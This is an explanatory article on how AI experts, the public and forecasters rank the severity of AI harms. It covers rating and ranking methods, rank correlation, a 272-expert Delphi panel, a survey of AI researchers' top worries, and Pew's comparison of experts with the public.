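# How far experts, publics and cultures agree on which AI harms are worst

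## What it means to rank harms by severity

People disagree about which harms from artificial intelligence (AI) are worst. A severity ordering is one person's or group's list of harms, from worst to least bad. Researchers study the disagreement by asking AI experts, members of the public and people in different countries to compare harms. Governments and companies cannot deal with every harm at once, so these findings bear on which ones they address first. A law that bans one use of AI but only regulates another also depends on somebody's view of which is worse.

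MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines 24 AI risks, from biased decisions to environmental damage. It is the public summary of Saeri, Graham and colleagues' survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most risks in such surveys fall under six broad kinds of harm, five of which have already happened.

- Physical injury: in October 2023 a driverless taxi of the company Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over.
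- Discrimination: some formulas for estimating kidney function give readings that are too high for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants more often. One of the experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues offered this case. The formulas are simple statistical models, but the mechanism is the same in larger systems.
- Privacy loss: Samsung employees leaked chip designs by entering them into ChatGPT, as another of the experts recalled. The definition that MIT gives covers company secrets as well as personal data.
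- Manipulation: in January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary.
- Job loss: in 2023 the chief executive of Dukaan, an Indian e-commerce company, announced that he had laid off 90 percent of its customer support staff after bringing in a chatbot.
- Mass catastrophe: no AI system has caused one, so the nearest example is a demonstration. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals altered a drug-discovery program to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, among them the nerve agent VX.

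### Severity, likelihood, concern and priority

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. Likelihood is how probable the harm is within a stated period. Concern is how worried people say they are, which reflects severity, likelihood and personal relevance. Priority for action is what people want dealt with first, which also depends on what would help and what it would cost.

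One person can order the same harms differently on each of these without contradicting herself. Take an invented respondent, a translator, who considers what AI might do in her own city over the next five years:

| Place | Severity | Likelihood | Concern | Priority for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass catastrophe | Privacy loss | Job loss | Privacy loss |
| 2 | Physical injury | Job loss | Mass catastrophe | Mass catastrophe |
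| 3 | Job loss | Physical injury | Privacy loss | Physical injury |
| 4 | Privacy loss | Mass catastrophe | Physical injury | Job loss |

Her ranking by severity is the exact reverse of her ranking by likelihood. She worries most about job loss because AI is taking over translation work, but she puts it last for action because she knows of no remedy she trusts. She puts data leaks first for action because she thinks a simple rule would stop most of them.

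Survey respondents also separate severity from likelihood when they can rate each one. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 AI researchers and 400 US voters to rate 18 scenarios on two sliders, one for likelihood, from 0 to 100 percent, and one for impact, from negligible to catastrophic. Both groups rated existential risks, such as the collapse of civilization, as less likely than economic or privacy risks but higher in impact. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, surveyed 4,800 Americans, who also rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but rated the impact of both about equally.

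The wording may explain some of that difference. Hoes and Gilardi asked how significant the impact of each outcome would be if it occurred. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, paired questions about likelihood and impact did not always describe the same event. For finance, the likelihood question was about a global meltdown, but the impact question was only about "financial problems". Both questions about extinction named extinction, so the mismatch in the finance questions could have made economic harms look milder by comparison.

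Other questions mix severity with likelihood. In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. They later realized that answers might reflect impact as well as likelihood, so they split the question. Saeri and colleagues designed their severity scores to combine the two. Each expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm to expect from a risk by 2030. An expert who thinks a harm would be disastrous but improbable puts most of the points on the lower levels, which lowers the score. The score is therefore closer to expected harm than to severity in the sense used here.

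Severity differs from concern. Overreliance on AI systems ranked 8th of 24 risks when Saeri and colleagues asked experts for their top concerns, but 20th by severity score. Part of the gap may come from who answered, because experts scored severity only for risks within their own field but could name any risk as a concern.

The word "risk" adds to the confusion. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg concluded that people's sense of risk depends mostly on the probability of harm, while their demand for protection depends mostly on its severity. *Are trivial risks the greatest risks of all*, a reply to him, argues that a large literature finds that both probability and severity matter for protective behavior. It attributes his result to his having asked about the risk of outcomes that were sometimes trivial, which led people to take "risk" to mean probability.

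Priority depends on more than severity. The standard ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues describe it, advises organizations to weight a risk's impact by its likelihood. Under that rule, a 1 percent chance of a harm that would kill 100 people (one expected death) ranks below a 90 percent chance of a harm that would kill two (1.8 expected deaths), although the first harm is far more severe. The rule still leaves out whether anyone can do something about the harm. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this, but they acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to start with risks they can reduce.

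### Ways of asking

On a rating scale, respondents score each harm separately, often from 1 to 5. Researchers can see both the order of the harms and how high the scores are overall, and respondents can give two harms the same score if they see no difference. But someone who has given discrimination a 5 cannot score a mass killing any higher. The steps between scores also have no fixed size. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a way to measure AI harms, notes that people may agree that financial loss is worse than inconvenience and less bad than bodily harm, yet disagree about how far apart these harms are. It therefore uses only the order.

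Asking respondents to rank harms gives the order directly and prevents them from calling every harm extremely serious. But a ranking cannot show whether the first harm is slightly or vastly worse than the second, or whether the respondent thinks any of them are serious. Ranking a long list is also tiring. Saeri and colleagues decided against a full ranking of their 24 risks partly because they expected the lower ranks to be noisy, and the experts who tested the survey found it artificial to rank beyond the first few.

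Some researchers asked respondents to name up to three top concerns, in no order. An official with a small budget faces a similar choice. But a harm that every respondent would have put fourth gets no votes, so the results don't distinguish it from a harm that nobody minds. Respondents can more easily compare two items at a time, and their choices can still produce a ranking. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected such paired choices from members of the US public and combined them into one ranked list, though the group's ranking may not match any one member's view.

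An open question ("What worries you most about AI?") lets respondents name harms that the researchers never thought of, in their own terms. But omissions are hard to interpret, because a person who does not mention privacy may think it unimportant or may not have thought of it. Coders also have to sort the answers into categories, and one may file "deepfakes" under manipulation while another files them under fraud.

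The remaining method is to ask for a number without an upper limit, such as a fine. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, used it for 66 kinds of harmful social media content, not for AI harms. Their 1,696 participants in eight countries named a fine for the person who posted each item and a sum that Facebook should spend to remove it. They also rated how upsetting each item was on a five-point scale. In the United States, the worst item, child exploitation imagery, scored 1.88 times as high as the mildest, clickbait-like "engagement abuse", on the five-point scale, and almost 15 times as high when participants could give any number.

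The contrast is real, but the questions differed in subject as well as scale. The five-point question was about being upset, and the money questions were about punishment and urgency. A ratio on a scale from 1 to 5 also means little, because it can never exceed 5 and it depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers ran from 0 to 4, the 1.88 would become about 2.5.

Answers also need heavy cleaning when participants can choose any number. One answer was a fine of 100 quadrillion dollars. Jiang and colleagues capped the highest 5 percent of answers, then rescaled each participant's answers to a range of 0 to 550,000. This made answers comparable across currencies and ideas of money, but it erased differences between harsh and lenient participants and means the factor of 15 is not a ratio of actual dollars.

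Legal research met the same problem earlier. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) asked people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases. The participants largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's actions were and how severe the punishment should be, but their dollar awards were erratic. Sunstein, writing alone, attributes this to "scaling without a modulus", meaning that people have no shared sense of what a given point on the dollar scale stands for. The dollar awards of one group of 12 people therefore poorly predict those of another. When people can choose any number, their answers can show how much worse one harm seems to them than another, but two people who feel the same way may still choose very different numbers.

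### Level and order

Two groups can differ in how severely they rate harms overall (level) or in how they rank them (order). An invented example with three groups and a five-point severity scale shows the distinction. The number in brackets is each harm's rank within the group, and d is the difference between its ranks in groups A and C.

| Harm | Group A | Group B | Group C | d (A minus C) | d² |
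|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | 4.5 (1) | 5.0 (1) | 4.5 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 4.0 (2) | 4.5 (2) | 3.0 (4) | −2 | 4 |
| Privacy loss | 3.5 (3) | 4.0 (3) | 3.5 (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Manipulation | 3.0 (4) | 3.5 (4) | 4.0 (2) | 2 | 4 |
| Job loss | 2.5 (5) | 3.0 (5) | 2.5 (5) | 0 | 0 |
| Average or sum | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | | 8 |

Group B rates every harm half a point higher than group A but ranks them in the same order. Group C has the same average rating as group A but swaps the positions of discrimination and manipulation, a disagreement that comparing only the averages would miss.

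Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how closely two orders match. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of harms and Σd² is the sum of the squared rank differences. For groups A and B every d is 0, so ρ = 1. For groups A and C the sum is 8 and n is 5, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

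With only five harms, two unrelated lists would reach a ρ of 0.6 or more by chance about one time in six, because 21 of the 120 possible orders give at least that value against group A. The formula also gives a swap near the top of the list the same weight as an equally wide swap near the bottom. If group C had swapped injury with privacy loss, or privacy loss with job loss, ρ would again be 0.6, although a disagreement about the worst harm probably matters more to a regulator.

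A difference in the overall level of ratings is ambiguous. Group B may think AI harms are worse, or its members may be readier to use the top of a scale. The voters in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues rated both likelihood and impact higher than the researchers did, but the broad pattern across kinds of risk was similar in the two groups. A gap like this bears mainly on how much a society should do about AI harms overall, and much less on which harms it should address first.

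### Who counts as an expert, and what people disagree about

No profession specializes in the severity of AI harms, so researchers define "expert" separately for each survey. Saeri and colleagues surveyed people who study harm for a living, requiring at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI policy or safety research, or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Participants then chose their own areas of expertise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote to 8,000 recent authors at three leading machine learning conferences. The 120 who took part (1.5 percent) included many people who build AI systems.

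That choice can change the result. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least concerned about catastrophe. (P(doom) is a common shorthand for the probability that AI ends in disaster.) Learning about AI safety may make people more concerned, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about it, and a single survey cannot establish which.

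Judging the severity of a harm involves both facts and values. Expertise helps most with the facts, such as whether a chatbot makes it easier to build a weapon or how many people a faulty medical system would injure. Ordinary respondents can miss these, and Jiang and colleagues warn against dismissing the harms their participants rated lowest, because some of the damage is not obvious to users. But someone who knows all the facts still has to decide whether a death is worse than the loss of a free election, and technical training gives no special authority on that. Similarly, Saeri and colleagues regard the disagreement in their results about who is vulnerable to a risk as largely empirical, so better evidence could in principle settle it, but they regard disagreement about who is responsible as largely a matter of values.

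Some disputes are about what the words mean rather than about facts or values. The expert who brought up the kidney formula asked whether "harm" meant all the deaths that follow from using it, or only those beyond what would have happened with the most plausible alternative. If the alternative is a costly blood test that the same patients could not get, the two readings may give very different answers. Another expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues made the same point about job loss. If 200 graphic designers who earn $50,000 each are out of work for a year, they lose $10 million, which counts as "substantial" harm on the survey's scale. A million software engineers on $100,000 would lose $100 billion, the threshold for "catastrophic", even if society as a whole became richer. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast and still rate the severity of job loss differently, because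 one counts only the losses and the other subtracts the gains.

A Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons in between, can clear up some of these misunderstandings. A researcher can also prevent them by specifying details such as the number of deaths, the period in which they occur, and the comparison with the same hospital without the system. If two people still rank the harms differently, their disagreement is more likely to be about values.

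## What expert panels and surveys of researchers find

Two large studies give very different impressions of what AI experts fear, but they surveyed different kinds of expert and asked different questions. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025, who put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10 percent or more for 18 of 24 AI risks. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of AI researchers for their single greatest worry, and only about 3 percent named existential risk.

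### How a Delphi study works

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for questions on which data are scarce and experts have to rely on judgment. It usually works like this:

1. The organizers recruit a panel and send every member the same questions. Members answer separately and explain their answers.
2. The organizers remove the names and show the panel the spread of answers, along with the reasons.
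3. Members answer again, and may change their answers or keep them. The organizers repeat this for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle.

Anonymity matters because people in a meeting tend to defer to whoever is most senior or sounds most certain. Even when answers are anonymous, some people may move toward the majority view simply because most others hold it.

Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could add comments. In October they saw histograms of the panel's answers, along with one another's comments, which were anonymous and accompanied by summaries, some written by AI. In November they saw the same kinds of material from the October round. The survey software filled in each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made keeping those answers the easiest option. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79 percent) completed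 all three rounds.

Panel members sometimes disagreed widely in their comments. On the risk that AI systems pursue their own goals, one expert doubted that any system outside private laboratories was advanced enough to have goals. Another thought that severe harm from misaligned systems remained probable even with safeguards, because developers were moving so fast.

### Who was on the panel

The panel members came from 37 countries, but nearly four in five were from North America or Europe. The table gives percentages of those who answered each question (211 for region, 227 for employer and 269 for gender).

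| Region | Employer | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| North America 43.1% | University 44.9% | Male 68.4% |
| Europe 36.0% | Other research organization 23.8% | Female 26.4% |
| Asia 8.1% | Other company 13.2% | Other 5.2% |
| Oceania 7.1% | Other organization 8.8% | |
| Middle East 2.8% | Government 5.3% | |
| Latin America and Caribbean 1.4% | Frontier AI company 4.0% | |
| Africa 0.9% | | |
| Other 0.5% | | |

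Only nine panel members worked for companies that build the most advanced AI. Two panel members came from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean, far too few to show how experts there rank AI harms. According to MIT, the participants also included risk managers at banks and staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes.

Saeri and colleagues' survey had a 20 percent response rate among the invitations they could trace (163 of 826). Other experts joined through a public form or professional networks. The team acknowledges that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may be more worried about those risks than other experts.

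The experts rated severity only for the risks in which they claimed expertise, about eight of the 24 on average. Lack of transparency in AI systems had the most self-declared specialists (163), and environmental harm had the fewest (34).

### Which risks the panel rated worst

In the study, which MIT FutureTech ran with the University of Queensland, the experts divided 100 points among levels of harm for each risk, according to how likely each level was to occur over five years. The researchers told them to use the highest level that applied if a risk could do several kinds of harm. A risk that severely damages privacy, elections and the economy therefore scores no higher than a risk that severely damages only one of them.

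The mean severity score weights each level by the points it received. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert gives 20 points to negligible harm (level 1), 30 to minor (2), 30 to substantial (3), 15 to severe (4) and 5 to catastrophic (5). The score is

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55.

The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organizations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These five risks had the highest means under business as usual:

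| Risk | Mean severity score | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Self-declared specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

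"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, malfunction or goals that conflict with human ones. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI as a weapon or to make one. "Competitive dynamics" is a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers AI systems that inadvertently mislead people, so deliberate propaganda falls under another heading.

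More than a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion or a worldwide loss of privacy would each count as a catastrophe. This broad definition partly explains how 18 of the 24 risks could reach a 10 percent probability. Saeri and colleagues describe the 10 percent mark as a reference point for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. The 18 probabilities cannot be added up because one event could count under several risks. For instance, an AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

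Mitigations reduced the expected harm from every risk, but unevenly. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points, to 7 percent. Five risks stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities (12 percent), weapons and cyberattacks (12 percent), environmental harm (12 percent), inequality and unemployment (11 percent), and power centralization (11 percent). The environmental harm estimate comes from the smallest group of specialists in the study. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it.

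Discrimination, privacy loss and deliberate manipulation ranked outside the top five. With mitigations, the panel put the chance of catastrophe from each at between 5 and 10 percent. Experts could still consider these harms serious. One specialist on discrimination expected biased systems in hiring, credit, insurance and healthcare to disadvantage millions of people. That expert put 70 points on substantial harm, 30 on severe harm and none on catastrophe. The resulting score of 3.3 is within 0.2 of the panel's highest mean.

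Manipulation is harder to rank because the list of risks splits it across three categories. One covers political propaganda along with surveillance, another covers scams and blackmail, and a third, dangerous capabilities, covers an AI system's own ability to persuade. An expert who considered manipulation the worst AI harm therefore could not have expressed that in a single rating.

### Why the order is fragile

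The order within the top five is not very informative because the five means lie within 0.05 points of each other. False information would draw level with the leaders if its specialists moved an average of five of their 100 points up by one level. Switching from business as usual to pragmatic mitigations lowered the means by 0.36 to 0.53 points, at least seven times that gap. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies, which could easily affect the means by more than 0.05 points.

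Sorting the risks by the chance of catastrophe rather than by mean changes the order. Competitive dynamics drops from a tie for first place to below power centralization. The risk that AI pursues goals in conflict with human ones is not in the top five by mean, but its estimated chance of catastrophe was about 17 percent, compared with 12.8 percent for false information. False information has a high mean because its specialists put more of their points on the middle and upper levels short of catastrophe. A government that mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes would therefore choose different priorities from one that wants to reduce total expected harm.

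The intervals show roughly how much the results depend on which experts answered. The team calculated them by bootstrapping. A computer draws many new panels at random from the real one, so that some experts appear several times and others not at all, and records how much the average varies. The intervals for the first four risks in the table overlap heavily, so their order could easily have been different with another sample of similar experts. The gap of almost nine points between dangerous capabilities and false information is more likely to be real. But bootstrapping can't correct for a panel that is more worried than other experts, because every simulated panel is drawn from the same people.

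Each risk also had a different group of raters, so the ranking can reflect differences in how high the groups tend to score. If specialists on power centralization score everything higher than specialists on false information do, power centralization may rank higher for that reason alone. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may be especially concerned about the areas they work in. They chose this design because judging so many technical risks takes specialist knowledge.

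The categories are a further problem. Dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap so much that they could almost count as one risk, and merging them would move another risk into the top five. Competitive dynamics is more a cause of harm than a harm itself. A race between companies hurts people only through what it produces, such as an unsafe medical system or a cyberweapon, and most of those results have their own categories. The panel also rated harm to AI systems, but the severity levels described only harm to people, property, institutions and the environment, so the team left this risk out of its main charts.

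The experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes. Their scores clustered around "substantial" harm, but they differed sharply on how many points to put on the top level. They disagreed more about dangerous capabilities, power centralization and AI with goals of its own, which have no record to learn from, than about risks that do, such as cybercrime, whose current costs researchers can estimate. Two of the five highest-rated risks are among those on which the experts agreed least. Three rounds of discussion did not settle these disagreements, and Saeri and colleagues did not test the severity scores for consensus.

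The experts agreed more about who would be hurt and who should act. They considered AI users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable to almost every risk, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. Even here they agreed mainly at the extremes of the scale, reaching consensus in 81 percent of cases where the typical rating was "extremely vulnerable" but only 14 percent where it was "moderately vulnerable".

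The panel's top concerns were scattered too. With up to three choices each, members most often picked these:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had chosen every risk equally often, at most 12.5 percent would have chosen each one. About twice that share chose weapons and cyberattacks, but almost three-quarters left them out. "Loss of consensus reality" means that people who see different AI-generated misinformation no longer share a common picture of the world. This risk and disinformation are closely related worries about truth and politics, and both were in the top five, which suggests that manipulation concerned these experts more than the severity ranking implies.

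Overreliance on AI ranked 8th on this question but 20th by severity, possibly because of how the severity levels were defined. Its harms include emotional dependence and weaker ties to other people, which none of the ten areas of harm in the definitions, such as physical injury, financial loss or privacy, covers directly. Specialists who followed the definitions closely had little reason to give overreliance a high severity score, however much it troubled them.

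### What AI researchers worry about most

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed AI researchers, whether or not they study AI's risks. They emailed 99,516 authors who had posted papers in four AI-related categories on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey was open from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and the final dataset has 4,260 responses, about 4 percent of those invited.

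Respondents worked in 92 countries, including the United States (25 percent), the United Kingdom (11 percent) and China (8 percent). About one in six worked in a low- or middle-income country. Of all respondents, 77 percent worked for universities or research organizations, and 81 percent were men. The survey was only in English, and O’Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in the survey's questions were more likely to respond.

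Some 87 percent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9 percent thought the risks were greater. They then answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, after software for finding topics had proved unhelpful. Each answer could go into up to three categories. The table shows the four most common worries and some others for comparison with the Delphi study.

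| Place | Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malicious use | 10.6% |
| 2 | Misuse | 9.9% |
| 3 | Misinformation | 8.8% |
| 4 | Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| 8 | Bias | 4.5% |
| 9 (tied) | Privacy | 4.0% |
| 9 (tied) | Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| 13 | Power concentration | 3.9% |
| 16 | Existential risk | 3.4% |
| 25 (tied) | Manipulation | 1.9% |

"Alignment and control" means keeping AI in line with human values and under human control, which some researchers see as the main way to prevent an existential catastrophe. Karanam notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more researchers named alignment and control than named existential risk itself. She sorted most of the answers, and found that existential risk made up about the same share of answers from universities as from industry.

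Some of these rankings depend on how the team drew the categories. O'Donovan and colleagues meant "misuse" to cover incorrect or inappropriate use, but their example of a powerful tool "in the wrong hands" could also describe malicious use. Karanam found that respondents often wrote about misuse without specifying who would do what, so some may have meant plagiarism and others biological weapons. Worries about powerful future AI are spread over several small categories. Adding alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment to existential risk gives at most 12 percent. That is more than any single category in the table, though not all of these answers were about catastrophe. One respondent in the "advanced AI" category wrote only that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), was "the most interesting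 one".

The researchers' answers also differed by gender and by their views on AGI. Women were more likely than men to name bias (8 percent against 4 percent). Half of all respondents thought AGI was inevitable, and 5 percent of these named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who rejected the idea. Those who rejected it were more likely to worry about hype (10 percent against 2 percent). People's expectations of AI seem to shape which harms come to mind, although the survey cannot show which belief came first.

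The same respondents gave different answers when they chose from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives. They most often selected disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime, though only 4 percent had named privacy as their greatest worry. The open question counted only the first harm that people thought of, so it can miss others that they widely recognize.

### How both results can hold

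The 3 percent and the 10 percent measure different things. A hypothetical researcher might believe that AI-assisted weapons have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and also see AI-generated fake news every day and expect it to get worse. In the Delphi study she would put 10 points on catastrophe for weapons, while in the University College London survey she might well write "fake news". Both answers would be honest, and a community of researchers like her would produce both results.

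A large earlier survey suggests that such people are common. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Much like the respondents in the London survey, these researchers were AI authors rather than risk specialists. Most of the gap between those percentages and 3.4 percent probably comes from differences in the questions asked.

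O'Donovan and colleagues criticize that survey, noting that its organizers focus on existential risk and arguing that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they could predict the future and hides how uncertain they are. The objection is partly right, since someone who has never thought about extinction still has to produce a number. But an open question that allows only one worry is also biased, toward harms that are familiar and in the news. O'Donovan and colleagues call their 3 percent figure a "corrective" to the attention that long-term risks receive. It shows that few researchers think of extinction first, but not that they would consider extinction less severe than misinformation, because nobody asked them to compare the two. In a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, AI researchers rated existential risks higher in impact than economic or privacy risks.

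"Catastrophe" also covers much more in the Delphi study than "existential risk" does in the London study. The Delphi panel would count a wave of AI-assisted fraud that cost $100 billion as a catastrophe, but a researcher in the London study who feared such a wave would probably have written "fraud" or "malicious use". The panel's figures are therefore not estimates of the chance of extinction, and the 3 percent is not evidence against them.

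Some of the difference probably reflects who answered, since researchers who know more about AI safety tend to worry more about catastrophe. Timing may also matter, because the field was changing quickly and the London researchers answered more than a year before the Delphi panel began. The two studies have no question in common, so comparing them cannot separate these effects.

No single harm stood out in either the Delphi study or the London survey. The Delphi experts' most popular risk received about 9 percent of their choices, assuming every expert used all three. The most common worry in the London survey made up 10.6 percent of the answers. By this measure, the specialists were about as divided as the wider field.

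Researchers who believe that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks may still consider some of those risks very serious. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues (2025), as summarized by O'Donovan and colleagues, 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, and another 21 percent were mainly positive.

### Experts and trained forecasters

Experts on a subject are not always good at estimating probabilities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may be less well calibrated than people who forecast regularly. (Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten.) Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

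The main comparison comes from a 2022 tournament described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023). The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but a large gap remained.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked the predictions that had come due and found no clear difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and the specialists. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. However, the specialists could be better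 at predicting what AI can do without being better at predicting how many people it will harm.

The Delphi figures are hard to check against such forecasts. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 percent, but one tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, not one million. They consider their own results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", or a factor of ten.

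For the severity ordering, a factor of ten is a lot. Suppose that the true chance of catastrophe from each of the top five risks is a tenth of what the panel estimated, and that the points taken away go to "severe" harm, one level down. For dangerous capabilities, 19.35 of the 21.5 points would move, which lowers the mean by about 0.19. The same calculation for all five gives this order:

| Risk | Panel's mean | Mean with a tenth of the chance of catastrophe |
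|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 3.34 |
| False information | 3.44 | 3.32 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 3.31 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 3.30 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 3.30 |

False information rises from fifth place to second, and the two risks most closely associated with mass death fall to the bottom. This reordering would require the experts to change only their estimates of how likely the worst cases are, not their views of how bad each harm is.

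## Where experts and the public were asked the same questions

AI experts and the public worry about many of the same harms, but the public worries more and expects fewer benefits. Separate surveys cannot establish this, because differences in wording can look like differences in opinion, but a few research teams have asked both groups the same questions. Most asked about concern or priority, and only a German study comes close to asking about severity alone.

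### Seven concerns in the United States

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. From August to October, it surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States, whom it found among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Both groups rated their concern about seven things on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". The table adds the percentages who were "extremely" and "very" concerned, so rounding may put a total off by a point. The number in brackets is each concern's rank within that group.

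| Concern | Public | Experts | Rank difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI impersonating people | 78% (1) | 65% (2) | 1 |
| Misuse of personal information | 70% (2) | 59% (3) | 1 |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% (3) | 70% (1) | 4 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% (4) | 52% (5) | 1 |
| Less connection between people | 57% (5) | 37% (6) | 1 |
| Job loss | 56% (6) | 25% (7) | 1 |
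| Bias in AI decisions | 55% (7) | 55% (4) | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (7 × 48) = 0.68.

The two orders are fairly similar, but the rank correlation (ρ) is imprecise. Two unrelated lists of seven would match at least this well about one time in 18. The public's four lowest concerns are within three percentage points of each other. If 59 percent of the public rather than 55 percent had been highly concerned about bias, ρ would have been 0.89. Counting only people who were "extremely" concerned gives a ρ of 0.77.

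Experts and the public differ most on job loss when compared by percentage, but most on bias when compared by rank. The gap on job loss is 31 points, the widest in the table, yet the two groups rank it only one place apart. Their percentages for bias are identical, but their ranks differ by three places, which accounts for half of the total squared rank difference of 18.

The public's greater concern also varies by item. Averaged over the seven items, 63 percent of the public and 52 percent of the experts were highly concerned. Job loss and human connection account for two-thirds of that difference. On the other five items, the public's figure was only about 5 points higher on average, and the experts were slightly more concerned about inaccurate information.

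The list leaves out physical injury and mass catastrophe, so the correlation covers only some AI harms. On a separate question, 35 percent of the public and 20 percent of the experts thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years. The gap was wider in general mood, with 51 percent of the public and 15 percent of the experts more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The public's mood has barely changed since. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites a recent Pew survey in which 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent more excited.

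### Seventy-one scenarios in Germany

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, wrote a much longer list of 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years. Some were welcome ("improves our health"), some harmful ("divides society") and some open to either reading ("runs companies"). After the team removed careless answers, the public sample had 1,100 people (the abstract gives 1,110) from a commercial panel that roughly matched the German population. The expert sample was 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany.

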